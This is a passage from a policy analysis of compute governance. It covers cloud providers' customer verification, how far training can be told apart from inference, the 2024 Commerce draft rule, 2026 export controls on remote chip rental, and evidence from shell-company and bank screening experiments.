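
Heim and colleagues put these checks into a larger plan, in which a provider has four jobs:

| Job | What the provider does | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects weights, training data and other secrets from thieves | Developers that share a provider also share its defences |
| Record keeping | Keeps high-level records of who used how much compute | Investigators can trace a model to a customer after an incident |
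| Verification | Checks identities, types of work and amounts of compute | Regulators can test a developer's own reports |
| Enforcement | Limits or withdraws compute | A developer without a required licence cannot go on training |

The plan has precedents. Airlines verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them, some countries require telephone companies to retain customer data, and cloud providers already have legal duties concerning child abuse images. Reporting is separate from the provider's four jobs. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, a provider would often keep its records private until it found a violation or received a lawful demand. Automatic reports would be reserved for cases such as very large training runs.

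Cloud providers already do much of the security work to keep their customers, and much of the record keeping to bill them. Of the other two jobs, verification requires new methods, and enforcement may require a provider to act against its own interests. Microsoft, for example, has a partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have partnerships with Anthropic. A provider that stopped one of these developers could lose a very large customer and damage an investment, so a government could not count on it to volunteer. Heim and colleagues call their plan a conceptual model and do not claim that it is ready to enact.

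### Can a provider tell training from inference?

If the rules treat training and inference differently, a provider has to determine which one a customer is doing. In 2023 Egan and Heim wrote that it was not always clear what customers used their compute for, since both can use many chips, and they left studying network traffic to future work. A year later Heim and colleagues judged that providers could "likely" tell the two apart using billing data and basic technical readings.

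The signals differ in how much they reveal:

| Signal | What it suggests | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | Whether a frontier run is possible at all | A popular model also needs many chips for a long time |
| How the chips are connected | Large training runs need fast links between machines | A customer may rent such a cluster and use it for inference |
| Network traffic | Training moves data mostly between machines, while a public service exchanges it with users | Internal inference, such as generating training data, has few outside users |
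| Power draw | Training holds a steady load, while a public service follows its users' day | A provider can fill quiet hours with other work |

No single signal reliably shows whether a job is training or inference, and newer training methods make even a combination of signals less reliable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores and adjusts its weights accordingly. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which is inference, so from the outside a training run may look like a mixture of the two. A classifier trained on older, more uniform jobs could easily misjudge such a run, and a developer could add misleading traffic to disguise it. Heim and colleagues list robustness against evasion among the open problems.

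The 95% accuracy described earlier, which researchers reached on ten types of model, would also be less useful in practice than it sounds. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a month, 10 of them frontier training runs, and a classifier mislabels 5% of the frontier runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would detect nine or ten of the frontier runs and raise about 50 false alarms, so more than four in five alarms would be false. This is only an illustration, since accuracy across ten categories does not translate directly into an error rate for telling frontier runs from other jobs.

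Errors do much less harm if the provider checks only customers above the compute threshold and starts by asking them a question. Egan and Heim treat usage patterns as a reason to check further. With 50 such customers, an error rate of 5% would lead to two or three unnecessary phone calls. The same error rate would be unacceptable in a system that stopped jobs automatically.

However good its classifier is, a provider cannot learn what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield a customer's work even from the provider, makes this harder. Heim and colleagues hope that the same technology could eventually let a customer prove a specific fact about its work while keeping everything else secret.

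### The draft rule's origins and reach

The federal rule is based on two executive orders. On 19 January 2021, the day before he first left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers briefly, attacked from them and moved on before investigators could identify them. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 extended the requirements to cover resellers and AI training. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

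The Department of Commerce published its draft on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April. Its version of customer screening differs from the one that Egan and Heim had proposed a few months earlier:

| | 2023 proposal | 2024 draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | Anyone above a compute threshold | Every foreign customer, however small |
| Owners | Those with substantial control or at least 25% | The same |
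| Stated purpose | A high-level account | None for an ordinary account |
| Government identity number | Yes, for owners | No |
| Automatic reports | Customers that match a high-risk profile | Foreign customers that train certain large models |
| Power to end service | Government order after a violation | "Special measures" against foreign persons or countries |

The proposal and the draft rule would have complemented each other. Egan and Heim suggested light checks for all cloud accounts under the 2021 order, and thorough checks for the few customers near the AI frontier. The draft rule included the light checks, but only for foreign customers.

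The draft rule covered rented servers, free trials, proxy services and networks that store copies of websites close to their readers. Someone abroad renting a small server for a few dollars a month would have gone through the same basic procedure as someone renting thousands of AI chips. That suits a rule against hackers, who need very little compute, but most of the checks would have had nothing to do with training AI.

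### The customer identification programme

Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification programme. It would first have had to find out whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States. If they were, the rest of the programme would not have applied.

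For everyone else, the provider had to obtain a name, an address, the locations where the customer would use the service, payment details, an email address and a telephone number. It also had to log the IP addresses the customer used to access the account. Before opening the account, it had to verify the customer's identity, with documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If it could not, it would follow its own written procedures on whether to refuse, restrict or close the account. It had to keep records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, compared with seven years in California's bill.

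The department would have supervised these programmes through yearly certifications. The draft required a provider's first filing to describe how it verified customers and what tools it used to detect the training of a large AI model, and to state how many foreign accounts it had not yet verified. A provider therefore had to show some method of classifying workloads, although the draft set no standard of accuracy for it. The draft would also have let the department demand a copy of the programme within ten days, carry out its own assessments and request an audit.

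One weakness of the nationality test is that a foreign company can set up a subsidiary in Delaware, which is then a U.S. person. Beyond the subsidiary itself, the draft covers only individuals who own at least a quarter of it or exercise "substantial control". If the foreign parent has thousands of small shareholders, the result depends on the control test, and the department was still asking the public what "substantial control" should mean.

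### Resellers and special measures

Many customers buy cloud services from a reseller, which rents capacity from a large provider and sells it on. The draft treated American resellers as providers with the same duties, though they could adopt the programme of the company that supplied them. It required American suppliers to make sure that each of their foreign resellers ran an adequate programme, and to end the relationship within 30 days if they knew that the reseller had not fixed a problem.

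Companies argued that the 2021 order did not extend to foreign subsidiaries of American providers, and the Department of Commerce agreed that such a subsidiary was not itself a U.S. provider. The American provider would still have been responsible for a subsidiary that resold its services. The rule would have been much harder to apply to a subsidiary that sold capacity on its own machines abroad, which matters for the export controls discussed in the next section.

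After an investigation, the Secretary of Commerce could also forbid or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for foreign persons in a country that many malicious hackers used as a base. These special measures would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended them.

This power would have been nearly useless for stopping a training run. It depended on malicious cyber activity, so a dangerous model alone would not have justified using it. It was also slow. The draft's introduction gives providers 30 days from publication to act, but the text of the rule contradicts this and gives them at least 180 days. Even 30 days is long enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100s to reach 10^26 operations.

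### Reports on foreign training runs

Section 7.308 would have required a provider to file a report when it knew of a transaction that led, or could lead, to a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. "Knowledge" would have included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, and a provider could not have escaped the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts. This went further than SB 1047 because the information would have reached the government.

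The report had to name the customer and its owners and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It also had to describe how the weights would be protected and any security incident in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code. Much of this is information only the customer has, so a provider would have had to obtain it by contract or by asking.

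Providers had to report a transaction within 15 days of its taking place or of learning about it. A foreign reseller had the same 15 days to tell its American supplier, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. For a large training run, the 15 days would start when the customer signed the contract, so the report would probably arrive before the run was far along. In one of the department's examples, a provider learns only during training that the model will be more capable than planned, and the 15 days could then end after the run does. In either case the provider could keep serving the customer, because the section did not require it to wait for a reply.

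Other examples in the draft rule address how the industry pays for compute. An American cloud company that invests in a foreign developer, partly through cloud credits, would have to report if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits for such a model. If an American company trained a model for a foreign client on machines in a rented building, the company would have to report, but the building's owner would not.

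The draft left open which models counted. It borrowed the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", added a list of uses that ranged from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation, and left the technical conditions to later notices. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in its summary, *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. That seems right, because almost any large language model can write persuasive disinformation. A numerical compute threshold would have made the duty much easier to follow, and the department said later notices might include one.

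### Exemptions, penalties and cost

A provider could be exempted from the identification programme by running an approved programme against abuse. The provider would list warning signs of abuse, monitor accounts for them and respond, under the supervision of its board or senior management. The Secretary would decide whether to grant the exemption after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and would count any cooperation with the police and any sharing of data with other providers in the provider's favour. An exempt provider would still have to report foreign training runs.

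Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties under the emergency powers act, with criminal penalties mainly for deliberate violations. A provider could be liable for failing to report a training run it should have known about, so it had reason to ask questions and to report doubtful cases.

The Department of Commerce estimated the yearly cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is so wide mostly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate covers 25 core providers. The high one also includes 1,812 telecommunications resellers, although the department thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

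The high estimate is therefore probably based on too many companies, but both estimates may be based on too few customers. The department assumed that each company would open 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year and spend about 20 minutes, or $39, on each. It also noted that four large providers dominate the market. If just one of them opened 100,000 foreign accounts in a year, the checks would cost it $3.9 million, about 14 times the low estimate for the entire industry. That would still be a small sum for such a large company. The department allowed an average of 20 minutes for a report on a training run, which is hard to believe for a document that covers four years of security incidents.

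The department could not quantify the benefits. It argued that attacks on American networks were costly and increasing, but had no data on how many a verification rule would prevent.

### Objections from industry and privacy concerns

The Department of Commerce had consulted the public once before, in September 2021, and its draft responds to the 21 comments it received. These comments concern identity checks and special measures; training reports were not yet part of the plan.

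Some commenters argued that the checks would fail because skilled hackers know how to get around them. The department's only answer was to let each provider design its own methods and adapt them to new threats. The objection is strong for cheap servers, since a criminal can buy a stolen identity and needs the machine for only a few days. It is weaker for AI training, where a customer needs thousands of chips for weeks, negotiates with sales staff and pays tens of millions of dollars. A false identity has to go undetected for much longer, and the provider can justify spending days on the check.

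Companies also feared the cost and expected to lose foreign customers to providers outside the United States. The department pointed to its flexible standards and the exemption in response to the concern about cost. It also promised that the Secretary would weigh the competitive harm before imposing a special measure, but that promise does not cover the ordinary checks, which would apply to every foreign customer from the first day. A small business in Brazil that dislikes sending its details to an American company under a national security rule could choose a local host, while a developer that needs 50,000 advanced chips has far fewer alternatives.

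Some commenters on privacy wanted the rule to respect European and Californian data protection law, while others wanted it to give police more access to data about website owners. The department replied that the information was either unprotected or exempt, but did not explain which information was which. Its one clear concession was to drop national identity numbers, which it considered burdensome and unnecessary. The department also required providers to restrict access to the records and protect them, for example with encryption.

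Limiting the rule to foreigners creates a further privacy problem. Providers would have had to question every customer to find out who was foreign, so Americans would have handed over personal details to show that the rule did not apply to them. The department recognized this and asked whether providers should have to delete those details afterwards. Egan and Heim's threshold, like California's, would exempt almost all private individuals, the people data protection law mainly protects.

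### After January 2025

Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, so no provider ever had to comply with the draft. The revocation left his own 2021 order in place, so the half of the draft based on that order kept its legal basis while the other half lost it. It is less clear what Commerce has since done with the surviving half, but the text shows how much of the draft could stand without Executive Order 14110.

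The identity checks on foreign customers, the duties of American resellers, the exemption and the special measures all come from the 2021 order, so Commerce could finish these parts without a new instruction from the president. The duty to police foreign resellers would have weaker legal support, because the 2021 order mentions people who sublet cloud services but the detailed instruction came in 2023. The reports on training runs lost their direct legal basis. The draft's formal list of legal authorities includes the 2021 order but not the 2023 one, and the 2021 order covers identities, records and access to accounts, not AI training. Commerce would need another authority to keep the reporting requirement in section 7.308.

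Under a final rule limited to the surviving half, providers would learn the names of their foreign customers, which would help investigators trace hackers. The government would learn little about AI development, because providers would not have to report training runs. Even the complete draft would not have covered most of the leading American developers, because they are not foreign customers. Heim and colleagues had recommended extending the records to domestic customers at the frontier to close that gap, and then adding verification and enforcement.

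## Export controls and chips rented from abroad

Because the Commerce Department never finished its rule on foreign cloud customers, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could generally still rent one in Malaysia, and American export rules did not require the data centre to ask many questions. On 19 November 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, began to require licences for large rentals of this kind. Congress has been working since 2024 on a bill with the same aim, the Remote Access Security Act, but the Senate has not passed it.

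### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia while the company sends in code and data and gets results back. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore advised that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS took this position in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

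This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but it made the chip controls much weaker than they looked. The government restricted advanced chips because of the computation they can do, and customers who rent the chips remotely can use that computation without having the chips shipped to them.

It also left screening to the provider. A chip exporter had to consider where its hardware was going, but the data centre receiving it could mostly decide what to ask its tenants. The data centre did have some reasons to ask. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) points out that giving a customer remote access to controlled technology can itself be an export, and that Americans who support certain activities may need a licence from BIS or the Treasury. Commerce also has catch-all controls on military-intelligence users, which it relied on in its June 2026 order against Anthropic.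 An ordinary Chinese technology company could usually rent chips without triggering any of these rules.

In October 2023 BIS restricted chip exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It did not specify whether a data centre that bought chips to rent to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as demand moved out of China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set licensing terms for chip exports worldwide, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce it.

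BIS guidance from the same month advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts is enough to run about 7,800 H100s, based on the server figures used earlier and before accounting for cooling. Exporters can use a size test to find sites where a large training run might take place, but they still have to find out who the tenants are.

### Who has been renting

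Estimates of how much compute China rents from abroad are rough. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on the bill by the think tank IAPS, cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. If that is right, rentals add about 60% to the advanced compute China would otherwise have, and almost equal the compute at Meta's whole Prometheus site in May 2026.

NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the US government has alleged that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres. It also mentions reports that the company sought access through data centres in Europe. The case is hard to assess because the article gives no number of chips, dates or penalty, and does not describe what the data centre operators asked Moonshot. If the chips had reached those data centres legally, renting them was probably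 lawful at the time, as most export lawyers then read the rules.

The suspicions around Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, are more serious. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government has wanted to put the company on a special entity list, which would restrict what American suppliers could sell it. This is a proposed sanction, not a finding of guilt. The government's wider concern is diversion, in which someone buys chips for a data centre in one country and then sends them to China. Diversion without a licence was illegal long before November 2026, regardless of the law on rentals.

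Trade figures cannot separate lawful data centres from diversion. According to JPMorgan, as reported by NDTV Profit, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to addresses in Singapore rose from 8% to 22% in the years after the export controls began. A billing address does not show where a chip is or who uses it, so the increase could reflect lawful data centres, diversion or multinational companies that pay their bills in Singapore.

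### Screening conditions on chips sold to China

BIS has also attached customer screening to some direct sales. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), it has since 15 January 2026 reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China case by case, where it previously presumed that it would refuse them. Three of the conditions concern remote users:

- The buyer must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.
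- The application must list remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.
- The receiving facility must manage and limit the capacity it rents out, for both training and inference.

These conditions make the Chinese buyer responsible for screening its customers, which are often other Chinese companies. BIS requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips before they leave the United States, but it relies on the screening measures described in the application. A cloud company's customers also change every week, so any list of users in the application soon goes out of date.

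BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and a total of 28.3 extra hours of paperwork. That is about 17 minutes per application, which is barely enough time to list the users of a busy data centre and not enough to check who owns them.

The policy also treats a Chinese company differently depending on where it wants to use the chips. BIS reviews an application for H200s case by case if the site is in Shanghai, but still refuses by default if the site is in Singapore. The conditions may now matter little in practice. Nvidia said on its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

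### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on a bill-tracking website, records 369 votes in favour and 22 against. The bill would add "remote access" alongside exports, re-exports and transfers throughout the 2018 act. The text in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines it as follows:

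1. A foreign person reaches an item under US export jurisdiction.
2. The person does so through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
3. The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
4. The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
5. The Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The bill would not itself forbid any rental, because BIS would still have to decide which chips, countries and customers need a licence. The bill also does not require providers to screen customers, but a provider that could be liable for negligently giving access would have a strong reason to find out who its customers are.

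Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the definition covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The House text actually covers any foreign person and names no country. His description fits the Senate version, which four senators from both parties introduced in December 2025 and which is narrower in several ways:

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
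|---|---|---|
| Who | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| What | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| How | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |

The last row has caused a dispute about managed platforms. With infrastructure as a service, a customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. On a managed platform, the provider also runs the underlying software, and the customer supplies only its code and data. IAPS wants the Senate to cover both, because a Chinese developer denied infrastructure as a service could train the same model on a managed platform. This is a good argument, since both services can use the same chips.

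The argument for a narrow text is that a broad one could give the executive branch power over much ordinary software. The House text probably covers software as a service, in which a customer uses a finished product such as a chatbot, so BIS could use it to control access to American AI models as well as to chips. IAPS tries to limit coverage to services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" a model. The word "operate" makes that limit unclear, because many companies run finished models for customers as a paid service.

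The bill had not passed the Senate by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Part of what it aims to do may instead become law through the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three other chip bills to that bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Senator Dave McCormick, the lead sponsor of S. 3519, supports those provisions. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

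### The November 2026 rule

Without waiting for Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of compute to restricted companies. Being aware of a high probability of this counts as knowing. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

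A large amount means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. It performs half as many 16-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP. This avoids the factor of two that a change in precision can introduce into thresholds written in FLOP.

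The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, so BIS has set the threshold far below what a frontier training run needs. The rule also covers inference. BIS adds up what restricted companies receive at one site or across "linked" sites that share work, so a data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of eight Chinese start-ups would exceed the threshold.

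The 2018 act still does not mention remote access, so BIS based the rule on the hardware. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though no chip moves. The operator then needs a licence, and this also applies to American companies that run data centres abroad. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for the whole rule, and notes that BIS lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. If a court agreed, the parts of the rule that cover chips already abroad would be most at risk.

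A data centre that already served restricted companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is weaker than a shutdown power because BIS can cut off the data centre's supply of new American chips but cannot shut down the chips already installed abroad.

### Which rentals were lawful

BIS also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. It now interprets the words "for an entity" to cover a data centre in which one restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the compute. Operators abroad therefore face two tests, which catch different rentals:

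| H100s at the site | H100s rented to one Chinese company | 2023 rule, as BIS now reads it | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | Applies | Below the threshold |
| 10,000 | 500 | Does not apply | Below the threshold |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | Applies | Licence needed |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | Does not apply | Licence needed |

BIS has invited companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and the companies seem to have the better case. BIS had published opinions that providing compute was not an export, and Freshfields still described rentals to Chinese customers as generally lawful in July 2026. A data centre that openly rented chips to a Chinese company in 2025 was following the regulator's advice. That advice did not cover smuggling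 chips into China or lying to an exporter about where they were going.

Nvidia has adopted the 50% test in its own sales. It has told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed by ABP Live. Nvidia can refuse a sale faster than BIS can bring a case, and a cloud company that depends on its chips has to take the threat seriously. But because the limit is a percentage, larger providers can do more business with restricted companies. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers and still meet Nvidia's condition, even though that is about 65 times the amount that needs a licence.

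### Finding the real customer

The November rule makes the chip supplier responsible for checking that the data centre screens its customers. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, the supplier must get information from the data centre about its customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives the supplier a commercial reason to ask, and a data centre that does not answer risks losing its chips.

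Ownership checks alone would miss some customers. Suppose a Chinese developer pays a start-up in Singapore to rent 2,000 chips, train a model and hand over the weights. The start-up is the tenant, and its owners may all be Singaporean. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule covers models trained for restricted companies, so the data centre needs to know who will receive the model as well as who is renting the chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they now need about their customers' customers.

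The low threshold makes such fronts cheaper. At $1.44 per chip-hour, the break-even price under SB 1047's cost test, 758 H100s cost about $800,000 a month, while a frontier customer spends tens of millions. A modest shell company could pay that without attracting much attention. A developer could also rent 700 chips at each of ten unrelated data centres and stay under the threshold at all of them. This would be practical for running many copies of a finished model, though awkward for training a single large one.

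As an exception, BIS requires no licence if restricted companies use the rented compute only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app, and the supplier reports the arrangement. The system may only rank, filter or suggest existing content. A data centre operator that does not read its tenants' code can't easily tell a recommender from a language model. A tenant could also run a recommender for part of the day and use the same chips to train something else the rest of the time.

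Past rentals don't show how well this screening will work. Before November 2026, a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia usually had no legal reason to hide its name, so correctly identifying it was little evidence that a provider could identify a company that was hiding. The new rule gives restricted companies a reason to hide, and BIS expects some of them to try. It says it wrote the ownership checks to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

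*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. This might help providers that already want to report a suspicious customer, but it would do little about those that prefer not to look closely at a customer paying $800,000 a month.

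### Cost, lost business and displacement

The industry's case against these controls has some merit, though the burden is hard to measure. Operators have to renegotiate contracts, find out who owns their tenants and apply for licences that BIS may refuse. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises them to prepare for interrupted service and lost revenue. Operators with several sites may also have to keep restricted customers on separate machines so that BIS does not count the sites together.

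If Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents around the clock at $1.44 an hour, they pay about $8.5 billion a year. The rule would not end all of this business, because BIS will consider licence applications case by case and the recommender exception may cover some of the work. Much of the loss would fall on data centres in Southeast Asia, which investors built partly for these customers. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports.

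The argument about displacement is weaker against the November rule than it was against the 2024 draft, which covered only American cloud companies. The November rule applies according to the chips used, so a Malaysian company renting out Nvidia hardware has the same duties as Amazon. A restricted company can avoid the rule by using Chinese chips, which would take business from American chip makers, but it would then be limited to what those chips can do. The exemption for American-owned recipients in the five countries may even move customers towards American cloud companies.

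Restricted companies can also rent chips inside the United States. Chips installed in Texas have not been exported, and National Law Review interprets the November rule as excluding American data centres. A Chinese developer could therefore need a licensed provider to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia but not in Texas. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap, because its definition does not depend on where the chip is.

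## What customer screening has achieved in banking and DNA synthesis

The November 2026 export rule depends on data centres finding out who is really behind a customer. Banks have tried to do this for decades, and some companies that make DNA to order have screened orders for nearly 20 years. Researchers have tested both industries by posing as suspicious customers, so the evidence about screening is better in these two fields than in compute.

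### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no staff or business of its own, but it can hold a bank account, which makes it useful to people who want to hide money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires countries to ensure that authorities can trace a company's real owners. Tracing them mostly depends on the firms that form companies for clients, because often nobody else asks for identity documents.

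Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether these firms ask customers for identification. They posed as consultants who wanted a confidential company and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries. They varied the emails at random. The control email came from a citizen of a rich country with little corruption. In other emails, the customer worked in government procurement in a corrupt country, or came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Some customers offered extra money for secrecy, and others mentioned the FATF rules or legal penalties.

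Of the firms' replies, 48% did not ask for certified identification, and 22% did not ask for any identification. But most emails got no reply. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) count 616 offers of an untraceable company from 7,146 approaches, or just under 9%. At that rate, a criminal would still have to write to only 11 or 12 firms on average to get an offer.

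Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, gives the results for each type of email. These are from the international sample, which the researchers kept separate from a mostly domestic American one:

| Email | Number sent | Offer with no ID | Certified ID required | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
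| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Legal penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |

(The remaining firms asked for identification but not for a certified copy.)

The rules required firms to ask riskier customers for more proof. Compared with the control, firms ignored more of these customers and were no more likely to ask the rest for certified documents. The researchers say that offering extra money made requests for certified documents fall "precipitously", which seems too strong for a drop from 18.9% to 14.2%. Offers to provide a company without identification also fell, so the money did not make an anonymous company easier to get.

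The differences between countries are more useful for designing a compute scheme. A customer had to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens to get an untraceable company, but only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. In the United States, which did not regulate these firms, 274 of the 660 that replied offered an untraceable company. Findley and colleagues found near-perfect records in several countries that did regulate them. Telling a firm about the international rules had no significant effect. The researchers could not assign regulation at random, so other differences between the countries may explain part of this large gap.

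They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. Offers that required no identification rose slightly, to 10%, and requests for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6% of all approaches. The two samples contained different firms, so this doesn't prove that screening got worse, but there is no sign that it improved. In the meantime several governments had set up public registers of company owners, but the entries often went unverified, and the British register listed an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

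Banks did not do much better. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes a related test in which researchers formed 12 real shell companies and tried to open accounts for them through 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries. About a third of the replies that asked for more documents did not specify that these had to identify the real owner. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk customers. Banks also did not favour a company with $30 million in yearly revenue over one with $500,000, which suggests that they were following a routine rather than weighing profit against risk.

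### How much criminal money the checks stop

Anti-money-laundering efforts are usually estimated to affect only a very small share of criminal money. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, cite a United Nations figure of 0.2% of illicit money seized and a Europol figure of 1.1%. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the effect on criminal finances below 0.1%. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reported a comparison of several countries in which the figures ranged from 0.1% to 3.3%.

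A survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services, put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022. Pol, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), cites a cost of more than $300 billion and compares it with about $3 billion recovered from criminals.

Both sides of that comparison are weak. Governments know roughly how much they seize, but nobody knows how much criminal money there is. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) gives the United Nations estimate of $800 billion to $2 trillion laundered each year. On that estimate, $3 billion is still only 0.15% to 0.4% of the total. But Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deterred criminals would also seize very little, so the share seized is a poor measure of success. The cost figure covers all work against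 financial crime, some of which banks would do anyway. Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and that his findings cannot be definitive.

Judge and Kashyap prefer to ask whether investigators use what the banks collect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies, and 72% had used the banks' reports of suspicious activity in existing cases. The US tax authority's criminal investigators found a related report on the main subject in more than 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution. This does not show that the reports helped. Banks and other firms filed 3.6 million such reports in 2022, up from about 60,000 in 1996, so many suspects will have one on file whether or not anyone reads it.

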